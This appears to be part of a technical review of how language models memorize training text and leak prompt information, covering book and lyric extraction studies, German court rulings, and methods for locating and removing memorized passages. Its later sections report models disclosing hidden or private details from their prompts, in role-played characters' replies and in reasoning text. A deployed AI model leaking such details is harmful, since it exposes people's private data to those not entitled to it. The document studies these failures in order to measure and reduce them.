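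Hubble avoids this, because chance alone decided which texts went into the training data. These are the AUROC scores of the simple loss method on its largest model, by number of copies:

| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 |
| Biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 |

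The method is close to useless for a text that appeared once in the corpus, where the best of the four methods tried reached only 0.58. A negative result is therefore almost no evidence of whether a private email or an obscure web page was in the corpus.

The Wikipedia comparison and the phone-number example have the same weakness as the inflated tests, since their controls are newer than the texts being tested. If newer practices have less memorable phone numbers, the old number will look memorized when it was only easier to guess. One check is to score both groups with an older model whose training ended before either group existed, because any gap between them can't then come from memorization.

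### Whole books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization of 200 books in 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several of the models were trained on. They moved a 100-token window along each book, about ten characters at a time, and computed $q$ for the second half of the window (the suffix) given the first. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix with $q$ above a chosen threshold.

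The table gives the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta over its training data:

| Model | Harry Potter, $q \geq 0.01$ | Harry Potter, $q \geq 0.5$ | Sandman Slim, $q \geq 0.01$ | Sandman Slim, $q \geq 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
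| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6 per cent for random passages from Books3, but this average does not show how much of a particular book can be extracted. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter* and a little help at the ends of chapters, the same model reproduced nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

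The researchers also tested books published after Llama 3.1's training had ended. In one of these, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix had a $q$ as high as $10^{-15}$. Their cut-off for extraction was 0.001, so chance is not a serious explanation for the passages they counted. Sometimes, though, a model can reproduce a passage because the text is widely available outside the book. Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a few stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which Coates quotes and which appear on many websites.

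A model may have memorized a book even when coverage is low. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent when the prefix grew from 50 to 800 tokens. Longer prefixes did not produce the same rise in the new book, so the extra text alone did not make the continuation predictable.

The 2026 study of matched comparisons replaced the fixed threshold with one for each book. It paired a book from Books3 with a later book by the same author and used the highest $q$ in the later book as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Coates's book, but effectively none of a fourth, *Killer Instinct*.

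A passage with a $q$ of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ samples to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing. Generating them at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 samples, only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable verbatim. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and would also appear within a realistic number of samples.

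Each threshold depends on a single control book. The researchers also removed quotations of older texts from the controls but not from the tested books, so these quotations can count towards coverage. But the main result doesn't seem to depend on borderline cases. When the researchers required scores 100,000 times higher than the threshold, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* was still 55.6 per cent.

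Other claims about books rest on much weaker matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study of fine-tuned commercial models, reported coverage of up to 85 to 90 per cent. Cooper, who helped develop the measures above, objects that it counted matches as short as five words, pooled across 100 outputs per excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, and a capable model can rebuild a short phrase from the names and events in a summary. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20 to 51 per cent although no output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

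Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as genuine extraction. The dispute is over the coverage figures. Running books published after the models were trained through the same procedure could settle it, but the study did not do this, so we don't yet know how much of the coverage is genuine extraction.

### How the Munich court inferred memorization

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers, has won two cases that depended on memorization, both at the Munich Regional Court. On 11 November 2025, the court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics, and that storing them in a model's parameters is a form of reproduction even if they exist there only as probabilities.

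The evidence was a comparison between the lyrics and the chatbot's answers to simple prompts. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. This reasoning is close to the researchers' rule about length, and it is sound for a long enough passage. It doesn't show which copy of the lyrics the models learned from, but the case did not depend on that. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts, that users are responsible for what they generate, and that a copyright exception for text and data mining covered its training. The court rejected all three arguments.

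The second case, against the music generator Suno, concerned the compositions of six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that GEMA tested Suno by entering each song's lyrics, title and musical style, without specifying melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. At a hearing in March 2026, GEMA presented evidence that the outputs matched the originals in melody, harmony and rhythm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*.

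Suno replied that its model contains only "mathematically learned patterns and generalized features" and that any similarity came from users' prompts and statistical correlations. But it admitted having used "Forever Young" during development, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a German news report. The court again ruled out coincidence and found that versions 3.5 and 4 contained all six songs in reproducible form. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared this to the way JPEG and MP3 files store a picture or a recording with some loss of detail.

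The court called GEMA's prompts simple and open-ended. The Decoder disputes this, since the full lyrics and title leave little doubt about which song is meant. But the prompts did not contain the melody, so a long matching melody is still good evidence of memorization. The evidence is weaker for rhythm, which the syllables of the lyrics partly determine, and for harmony, because many pop songs share the same chords. A matched control would use the lyrics, titles and styles of songs released after Suno's training. Listeners would judge how closely each output resembled the original song, without knowing which group it came from. If the outputs for the newer songs were just as close to their originals, the resemblance would be due to the prompts.

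Neither ruling was final when the Suno judgment came out on 31 July 2026. OpenAI had appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Suno was considering an appeal, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*.

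## Finding where memorized text is stored and why it was memorized

The Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, but it did not need to ask which parameters held them. An investigator with open weights can try to find out. A memorized passage is an easier target than a fact because its wording is fixed, so one number shows how well the model knows it. For a passage $x$ with prefix $p$ and suffix tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$, this is the average loss

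$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(s_t \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

To localize the passage, the investigator looks for the parts of the network that keep this loss low.

### Ways to search for a passage

The simplest method computes the gradient of the loss $\ell(x)$ with respect to every weight. A large gradient means that a small change to that weight would change the loss a lot. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied gradients in a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters. To check whether the high-gradient weights store the passage, an investigator changes only those weights and tests whether the model stops reproducing the passage but otherwise behaves as before.

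A gradient describes only tiny changes, and a model that is nearly certain of the next word barely reacts to those. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), instead adds up gradients along a path. For a neuron with activation $h_i$, the path runs from zero to the layer's actual activations $h$:

$$\text{IG}_i = h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha h)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha$$

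Here $P$ is the probability of the correct token. Ablating one neuron at a time and measuring how much the loss rises needs no gradients, but it takes a separate run for each neuron.

A learned mask tests many neurons together. The investigator freezes the weights, multiplies each neuron's activation by a number $m_i$, and trains these numbers to minimise

$$\ell(x; m) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

The second term pushes the model to reproduce the passage with as few neurons as possible. In the version called Slimming, many mask values end up between 0 and 1, although the investigator will later have to either keep or delete each neuron. The Hard Concrete variant pushes the values towards 0 or 1. Both versions find neurons that are enough to reproduce the passage, but the investigator has to delete those neurons to learn whether the model needs them.

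### Two benchmarks for localization

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built two benchmarks for methods that locate memorized text within a model. The first used 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. For each sentence, they fine-tuned only the output weights of a random 0.1 per cent of the feed-forward neurons until the model had memorized the sentence almost perfectly. They could then count how many of those neurons each method found.

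The second benchmark uses passages that the models had memorized in pretraining, about 500 for each Pythia model. The researchers switched off the neurons that a method had picked for one passage. They then measured how many suffix tokens the model still predicted correctly, both in that passage and in all the others. These are the results for Pythia 2.8B when each method could pick 0.5 per cent of the neurons in a layer:

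| Method | Injected neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete mask | 86.7% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming mask | 73.9% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Size of activation | 52.5% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.2% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Switching off one neuron at a time | 26.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

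Every method does far better than chance, and the learned masks do best on both benchmarks, probably because they select neurons jointly. But the first benchmark is likely to be easier than real cases, because the researchers forced the text into a small set of neurons and froze everything else. When they spread the text over 1 per cent of the neurons, Hard Concrete found only 72.1 per cent of those neurons, even with proportionally more picks.

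No method fully succeeded on the second benchmark. The models initially predicted nearly 100 per cent of the target's tokens, and Pythia 2.8B still predicted almost half of them after the best deletion. The test supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, and a model writing on its own would make errors sooner. Integrated gradients looks the most precise, but partly because it removes less. With only 0.1 per cent of neurons deleted, Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.0 points on the target and 3.7 on the other passages, which is still less precise than integrated gradients at a similar level of erasure. In the two other models tested, the methods were about equally precise on this comparison.

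The damage to other passages tended to affect related text. In GPT2-XL, deleting the neurons identified for one mailing address also made the model worse at other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar confusion with one another. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods fail to find the right neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. If the model does share neurons this way, no method can find a set that stores only one passage.

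Deleting neurons across 47 layers removed much more of the target passage than deleting the same total number in one layer. The exception was an early layer whose loss hurt every passage. The text is therefore stored across many layers, and finding one important layer doesn't show that the text is stored there.

Later work focused on removing memorized text. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia and colleagues found that most earlier methods were either fast or effective, but not both. Their best method, BalancedSubnet, uses a list of passages to forget and a list of passages to keep to learn which weights to switch off.

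### Separating memorized text by loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, look for all memorized text at once instead of one passage. They use K-FAC, the approximation to the Hessian that also appears in influence functions. For a weight matrix $W$, they collect the activations $a$ going in and the loss gradients $g$ at its output over about 20 million tokens, and compute two averages:

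$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the matrix splits into components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top$$

The curvature of the loss along each component is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The researchers keep enough of the highest-curvature components to account for 60 per cent of the total curvature and delete the rest.

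Deleting the flat directions is consistent with earlier studies that linked memorized examples to sharp curvature, because the curvature here is averaged over the whole dataset. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for every passage, and another has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the others. The averages are 1 and 0.01. A direction that matters a great deal to one memorized passage therefore looks flat on average, while directions that many passages share keep their curvature.

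In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers edited three layers and measured how many memorized continuations the model still reproduced exactly:

| Edit | Memorized training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

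Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. None of the methods used the quotations for training, and BalancedSubnet, which learns from examples, generalized poorly to them. The curvature edit doesn't need a list of memorized passages, although the researchers used one to choose which layers to edit.

The last row weakens the case that curvature itself is what matters. The edit in that row ignores the loss and removes the smallest components of the matrix (in a different layer), with nearly the same result. In the 1-billion-parameter model, however, the curvature edit left fewer quotations intact, 27.7 per cent compared with 39.6 per cent for the other edit.

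The edit also shows which other abilities rely on the same directions. The edited model's scores were 95 to 106 per cent of the original's on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions without a source text and 66 to 74 per cent on arithmetic. In one word problem, it wrote the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely fell on facts such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78 per cent relative to the original on companies' chief executives. Removing memorized text this way may therefore cause more false answers about obscure facts.

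Arithmetic may depend on these directions because the model has memorized sums or because exact calculation needs specialized machinery, and Merullo and colleagues can't tell which. They also don't claim to have erased the memorized passages, since removed text often returns after further training.

### Why deletion damages general ability

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether the kind of memorized text affects how well it can be removed without harming the model. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories seen once and 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Integrated gradients removed the random strings effectively, with little damage to the model. It was worse at removing the ordinary repeated stories, and removing them did more harm to the model's predictions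 on new stories.

The likely reason is that the model produces a memorized story with many of the same mechanisms it uses for any other story. To recite "the little girl ran to her mother", it can use its knowledge of grammar and add only what is specific to that sentence. Ghosal and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear network, that training does not converge to a solution that keeps memorization in separate features.

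Ghosal and colleagues tried and failed to separate memorization from general learning by letting repeated text update one group of neurons and all other text update another. The model learned more slowly because the general neurons could no longer learn from the repeated text. Deleting the memorization neurons also still harmed the model, because both groups had been active throughout training and the general neurons had come to depend on the memorization neurons.

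Memorization sinks avoid both problems. The model has shared neurons, which are active for all text, and each repeated document also has its own set of sink neurons, which are switched off for other documents. Between repetitions of a document, training on other documents partly overwrites what the shared neurons have memorized, but it doesn't update that document's sink neurons. Memorized text therefore accumulates in the sink neurons, and the developer can remove it after training by deleting those neurons.

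Ghosal and colleagues tested this design in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on web text with repeated stories added. Under standard training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed more than half of that gap, so some of the memorized text evidently stayed in the shared neurons. The remaining model predicted ordinary text as well as a standard model did. The developer has to identify repeated documents before training, though the design tolerated errors in up to 10 per cent of the document labels. Investigators using this design know in advance where to look for memorized text, but they can't apply it to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

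### Privacy neurons

In 2023 Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older Google language model, on emails from the energy company Enron, then applied integrated gradients to it. They reported that a set of "privacy neurons" was tied to private data and that switching these neurons off erased the data.

Chang and colleagues' benchmarks confirm that integrated gradients finds neurons that matter far more to a memorized passage than random neurons do. It is doubtful, though, that these neurons are specific to private data. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons shared by many private items, so their result doesn't show that one person's details are stored in their own neurons. The confusion among mailing addresses suggests that they often aren't. The neurons could also help the model write any address or phone number, private or not.

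Personal data might still be easier to remove than prose. The digits of a phone number follow no grammar, so they are more like Ghosal and colleagues' random strings than their stories. Before labeling a neuron a privacy neuron, an investigator should switch it off and test whether the model can still do three things: repeat other people's memorized numbers, recite public numbers such as a government helpline, and copy a new number from the prompt. If these abilities decline as much as recall of the targeted number, the neuron probably handles numbers in general. Other sets of neurons could nearly replace the sparse sets that predict hallucination, so it is worth repeating the search on resampled data here too.

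Even a successful deletion may leave private information exposed. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the neurons picked by integrated gradients lowered accuracy on the target passage by 32.3 percentage points. The model still predicted about two thirds of the tokens correctly, which could be enough to reveal most of an address.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Finding the neurons that store a passage doesn't explain why the model memorized it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth et al., 2024) addresses that question by dividing memorized text into three kinds. A model recites text that occurs many times in its training data, such as a famous speech. It reconstructs text that follows a predictable template, such as a numbered list, by continuing the pattern. It recollects other text that rarely appears in its training data.

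The likely cause of recitation is duplicated text in the corpus, so removing the duplicates should help. The likely cause of reconstruction is the regularity of the text, so removing the document may change nothing. Recollection is the hardest of the three kinds of memorization to explain, because neither repetition nor an obvious template accounts for it.

Copies of a passage are easy to undercount. Removing duplicate documents does not remove a paragraph that many different documents quote. An exact search also misses near duplicates, such as the same press release with another date, so a passage that seems rare may appear dozens of times in slightly different forms. An investigator should therefore search for shorter pieces of the passage before calling it a recollection.

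*Guess or Recall?* (2025) questions whether recollection, meaning memorization of text the model has seen only a few times, is a separate category. Image-recognition networks trained on Pythia's attention weights to sort passages into categories revealed no distinct attention pattern for such text. The best-fitting categories were text the model guesses from general language ability and text it recalls because of heavy duplication. A large share of extractable passages were guesses. The study covers only Pythia and leaves out the feed-forward layers, where a difference could still exist.

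### Following memorization through training

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, September 2026) offers an explanation for why some text needs many repetitions to be memorized and other text doesn't. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers chose 32 "recited" passages, which have more than five copies in the corpus, and 32 "recollected" passages, which have five or fewer. They took these from an earlier study's list of passages that the model continues exactly for 32 tokens, but could not confirm this for about 10 to 20 per cent of them. Two control groups of 32 passages had similar numbers of copies, but the model could not continue them exactly.

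The method splits each change in the loss on a passage $x$ into contributions from the separate parts of a training update. A part $u$ contributes

$$I(x) = -\|\Phi(x)\|\, \|u\|\, \cos(\Phi(x), u)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the update. The three factors are how sensitive the passage is to changes in the weights, how large the update is, and how well the two align. Positive alignment lowers the loss, and negative alignment makes the model forget.

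For Pythia 1B, the first two factors followed similar trends in all four groups, but alignment differed. When a passage was in the training batch, its alignment with the resulting update was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, about 0.25 for recollected text and about 0.18 for the controls. Updates from other data worked against the recited passages from step 256 onwards, mostly in the lowest layers, but had almost no net effect on the recollected ones. This suggests that recited text needs many copies because training keeps overwriting it, while recollected text survives because other updates barely affect it. Some of that difference comes from selection, since a rare passage that other updates had overwritten would not have qualified as recollected.

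The researchers inserted each passage into a simulated batch at some of the saved checkpoints, estimating one missing part of the optimizer's state and leaving out another. They did not trace the passage's real occurrences in training, so the results show only what effect a copy would have had at each of those checkpoints.

Eichin and colleagues also conclude that much memorization happens very early, because the loss on recollected passages fell below the loss on controls by about step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. But a passage with at most five copies, scattered at random, has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing by then. Most of these passages must either have been easier to predict from the start or have had near duplicates that the exact count missed. This fits the view in *Guess or Recall?* that many extractable passages are guesses.

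Memorization came later in small transformers that Wang and colleagues studied using an artificial language, where predictability is known exactly. The models at first improved equally on training sentences and new ones. The larger models then began to encode the training sentences in fewer bits than the grammar alone allows, and became worse at new sentences as they did. Unlike Pythia, these models saw their data many times, so the timing may not carry over. But the contrast is a good reason to subtract predictability before estimating when a model memorized a text.

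Eichin and colleagues then tested their account by disabling parts of the model. When they set the most influential 0.002 per cent of Pythia 1B's internal parameters to zero, it no longer reproduced any of the 64 memorized passages, and the loss on the controls rose by less than 0.1. Switching off a single attention head in the first layer left only six of the 64 intact, but raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, no single head they tried had this effect.

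The parameters clearly matter, but the measure overstates how much memorized text is lost. A passage fails the test if even one of the 32 tokens is wrong, so a small loss of precision can make nearly every passage fail. The researchers also chose the parameters using the same 64 passages together, so the result suggests that many memorized passages rely on the same parameters, but it doesn't show where any one passage is stored.

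### Model size and the order of training

Larger models memorize more, and weaker forgetting may be part of the reason. Eichin and colleagues found that other training data and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, did less to overwrite memorized text in larger Pythia models. In the largest, weight decay even slightly favoured the memorized text. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect of size in their artificial language. The largest model exceeded how well the grammar alone allowed training sentences to be encoded by the widest margin, while the smallest never exceeded it by much.

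When a text appears in training also matters. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that a model can memorize a passage, forget it and memorize it again when another copy arrives. This would explain why Wei and colleagues' finished 1-billion-parameter model showed no sign of having memorized the texts they planted only in the first quarter of training.

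An investigator who has saved checkpoints and a record of the data order can look for these causes directly by plotting the probability the model assigns to the passage throughout training. A high probability before the first copy appears suggests that the text is predictable or has a near duplicate earlier in the data. A probability that jumps after each copy and falls in between suggests recitation, and a single lasting jump suggests recollection. The investigator can also run comparable passages from outside the corpus through the same checkpoints to measure how much of the rise comes from the model's general improvement.

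## Tracing leaks of information held in the prompt

A training record can't explain a leak of something the model first received in its prompt. Suppose a clinic's assistant has a patient list in its system prompt and tells one patient another patient's file number. The investigator already knows the number came from the prompt, but still has to find out why the model used it. Deleting documents from the training data would not have removed the number from the prompt, although training may have taught the model to handle confidential text badly.

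### The planted-value test

To find out whether a leaked value came from the prompt or from training, the investigator replaces it in the prompt with a random value, repeats the request, and then tries other random values. If the output follows each change, the value came from the prompt. If the model keeps giving the original value, it probably memorized that value in training. If each replacement is four random digits, a model that was guessing would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching three in a row.

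The investigator also needs a run with the value deleted from the prompt, because the same text can be in the training data too. For example, a clinic's public phone number may be in the system prompt and on many websites. Replacing the number shows that the model copies whatever the prompt contains, but the investigator has to delete it to find out whether the model could have produced it anyway.

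Guessing is a bigger problem when the answer is yes or no, or a small number. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, put invented personal records in the prompt and asked questions whose answers depended on another person's record. He repeated each question with a twin record that differed in one field, which changed the right answer. When run without thinking, most models answered 56 to 88 per cent of the questions but got both twins right in only 2 to 26 per cent of pairs, so a right answer to one version alone would have been weak evidence of a leak.

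Searching the output for the planted value can also miss indirect leaks. Holtzman and West's secret word, for example, shaped stories that never stated it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports more leaks of this kind.

### How a model copies from its prompt

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the best-known copying mechanism, which uses two attention heads in different layers. If the prompt contains "Larsen 4816", with each part a single token, the first head records at the position of "4816" that the previous token was "Larsen". When the model later writes "Larsen" in its reply, the second head, called an induction head, uses that information to find the position of "4816" and raises the probability of "4816" as the next token.

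Researchers identify induction heads by giving the model a prompt that contains the same random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads help it predict the second copy. Statistics learned in training can't explain success on a random sequence, so the model must be using the prompt.

Ablation supports a causal role for induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Barez and colleagues say the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, so an investigator can't assume that such a simple pair of heads copied a file number in a commercial assistant.

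Copying also explains only how the number reached the output. The model needs the same copying ability to quote a document for someone entitled to read it.

### How a model keeps track of who knows what

A model that gives a file number to one patient but withholds it from another has to connect each person with what they are allowed to know. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a related ability in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, if Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, the model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in her container.

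The researchers replaced the activations at the last token of this prompt with those from a second story, which had different drinks and the characters in the opposite order. The correct answer for the second story was "tea". In Llama 3 70B, patching a layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The patch carried over a reference to the first drink mentioned, and the model then retrieved that drink from the original story. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because by then the activations contained the drink itself.

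In what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, the model copies a reference both to where the information is stored and to the later place where it is used. An induction head relies on a copy only where the information is stored. If one character in the story can see the other, the model forms another reference for that relation and uses it to retrieve what the observed character did.

These models can therefore represent who saw what. But the researchers used only stories that the models answered correctly, so the experiments don't show which step fails when a model leaks information.

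### Characters who use what they cannot know

Role-playing gives a clear test of whether models act on such information. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters in short scenes. The prompt described an event and stated whether the character could perceive it. A companion then asked the character about the event. Each scene had a second version that changed only the hidden fact.

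In one scene, Alex says that a glove is in the church, and the prompt marks this speech as inaudible to another character, Mira Sen. In a second version of the scene, Alex says that a broom is in the stairwell. Speaking as Mira, Qwen3.5-9B replied "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church" in the first version and named the broom and the stairwell in the second. When Zhang asked the model separately whether Mira had heard Alex, it correctly said no both times.

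Zhang scores each reply by its net use of the hidden fact:

$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil})$$

$I(\text{target})$ is 1 if the reply names the object or place in its own scene, and $I(\text{foil})$ is 1 if it names the object or place in the twin. Otherwise each is 0. Both of Qwen's replies score 1. A model that always guessed "the church" would score 1 in the first version and −1 in the second, so its average would be 0. The average over all models and scenes, in percentage points, therefore measures how much more often replies contain the hidden fact than they would by guessing.

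Zhang ran 11 open-weight models on a confirmation set of 96 new scenes with invented characters:

| Hidden event | What the character can still observe | Net use, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Speech it cannot hear | Nothing | 74.7 |
| Speech in a language it does not know | Someone speaks in that language | 35.6 |
| Action it cannot see | Someone seems to put something away | 60.6 |
| Private message to someone else | Someone sends a message | 72.0 |

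When Zhang replaced each hidden event with only what the character could observe, net use fell from an average of 60.7 points to zero. The characters still used permitted information as often as before. This replacement is the deletion run of the planted-value test, and it confirms that the facts came from the prompt.

### Why a correct answer about access did not stop the leak

Misreading who could perceive the event explains little of the leakage overall. In the confirmation set, net use was also 60.7 points among replies where the model had answered the access question correctly. Some models did misread this, however. In an earlier set of 288 scenes with foreign speech, GLM-4.7-Flash said every time that the character understood it.

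Zhang asked the access question in a separate run, so a correct answer shows that the model can work out the boundary when asked, but not that it did so while speaking as the character. In another test, the models had to list what the character could perceive before replying. Six of the 11 listed inaudible speech in 39 to 93 per cent of cases. Only two models had often misjudged audibility when asked directly, so at least four of the six listed speech that they would usually say the character couldn't hear. Models that left inaudible speech off their lists leaked almost nothing in their replies.

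Zhang suggests that the habit comes from fiction, which often tells the reader what a character failed to notice. Models told to write the line as the scene's author leaked 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for inaudible speech, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play. These results fit this explanation, but a model that ignored the access information would produce much the same results. Testing the role of fiction would require comparing models trained on different amounts of it.

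The prompt's layout also affected leakage. Gemma-4-31B's net use of inaudible speech rose from zero to about 60 points when Zhang changed only how the prompt arranged the scene's details. On new scenes, the same change raised it from 0 to 96. For Qwen3.8-27B, the description of the character had the largest effect. Zhang did not examine activations, but activation patching between such pairs of prompts could help find the layer where the leak arises.

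All six proprietary models used permitted information in about 99 per cent of control replies, and five of them rarely leaked in the main tests. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose net use was 26 points when the prompt only listed the languages the character knew. More reasoning effort reduced this to 3 points. Thinking rarely helped the open-weight models.

### Privacy norms inside the network

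Real assistants face a similar problem with private information. Under the theory of contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the norms of its context, including who receives the information and on what terms. A doctor may discuss a diagnosis with a specialist but not with friends at dinner. In the simulated conversations in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), models shared information both with people who were entitled to it and with people who were not.

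A test for leaks also needs to score whether an assistant shares the information it should, since an assistant that withholds everything never leaks. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, lists what each message must include and what it must leave out, and scores the two separately.

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for privacy norms in the activations of four models. Their probes separated appropriate from inappropriate disclosures perfectly at the best layer. Yet Llama 3.1 8B leaked information in 42.5 per cent of 200 role-play scenarios, only half of which called for secrecy. On ConfAIde, an independent benchmark, the four models leaked in 24 to 39 per cent of cases.

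Wang and colleagues conclude that models encode privacy norms but fail to act on them. However, they probed the model on prompts that asked it to judge a practice, while the leaks occurred in role-play, so the results don't show whether the model encoded the norm when it leaked. Zhang's separate access question has the same limitation. The probe was also trained on examples built from templates, so it may partly have learned phrases such as "dinner party", and it scored at most 0.84 on ConfAIde examples. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) offers a closer test because it probes the model's state immediately before the response. Its probes recovered how much the model should disclose about a location, but the response did not reliably reflect this.

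Wang and colleagues also steered the models along three directions, for the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing. Moderate steering along all three cut Llama 3.1 8B's leak rate on ConfAIde from 24.1 to 2.6 per cent, but steering along any one alone raised it above 50 per cent. Steering along all three slightly raised Llama 2's rate. The directions clearly affect disclosure, but a developer can't assume that strengthening a privacy-related direction reduces leaks.

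### Private details in reasoning text

A model that leaves a detail out of its answer may still write it in its reasoning, which an interface may display or a log may keep. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies, depending on the model, contained protected records in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly help. With thinking on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked records fell from 55 to 42 per cent, but 65 per cent of its replies leaked them in either the answer or the reasoning.

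Other studies also found leaks in models' reasoning that were absent from their final answers. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), the leak rate in tool-using agents' final answers fell from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent with reasoning on, but some leaks appeared only in the reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave confidential text to unauthorised users, but summaries of its reasoning often included that text.

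Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, examined why this happens. They told eight reasoning models to replace private details with placeholders while thinking. Seven used a placeholder in about 1 per cent of their reasoning texts or fewer, and the eighth in 5 per cent. The researchers then classified 100 leaks in reasoning and 100 in answers. In 74.8 per cent of the reasoning leaks, the model simply recalled the detail, for example by writing down a user's age before deciding whether to share it. The most common cause in answers, at 39.8 per cent, was that the model misjudged what the situation called for.

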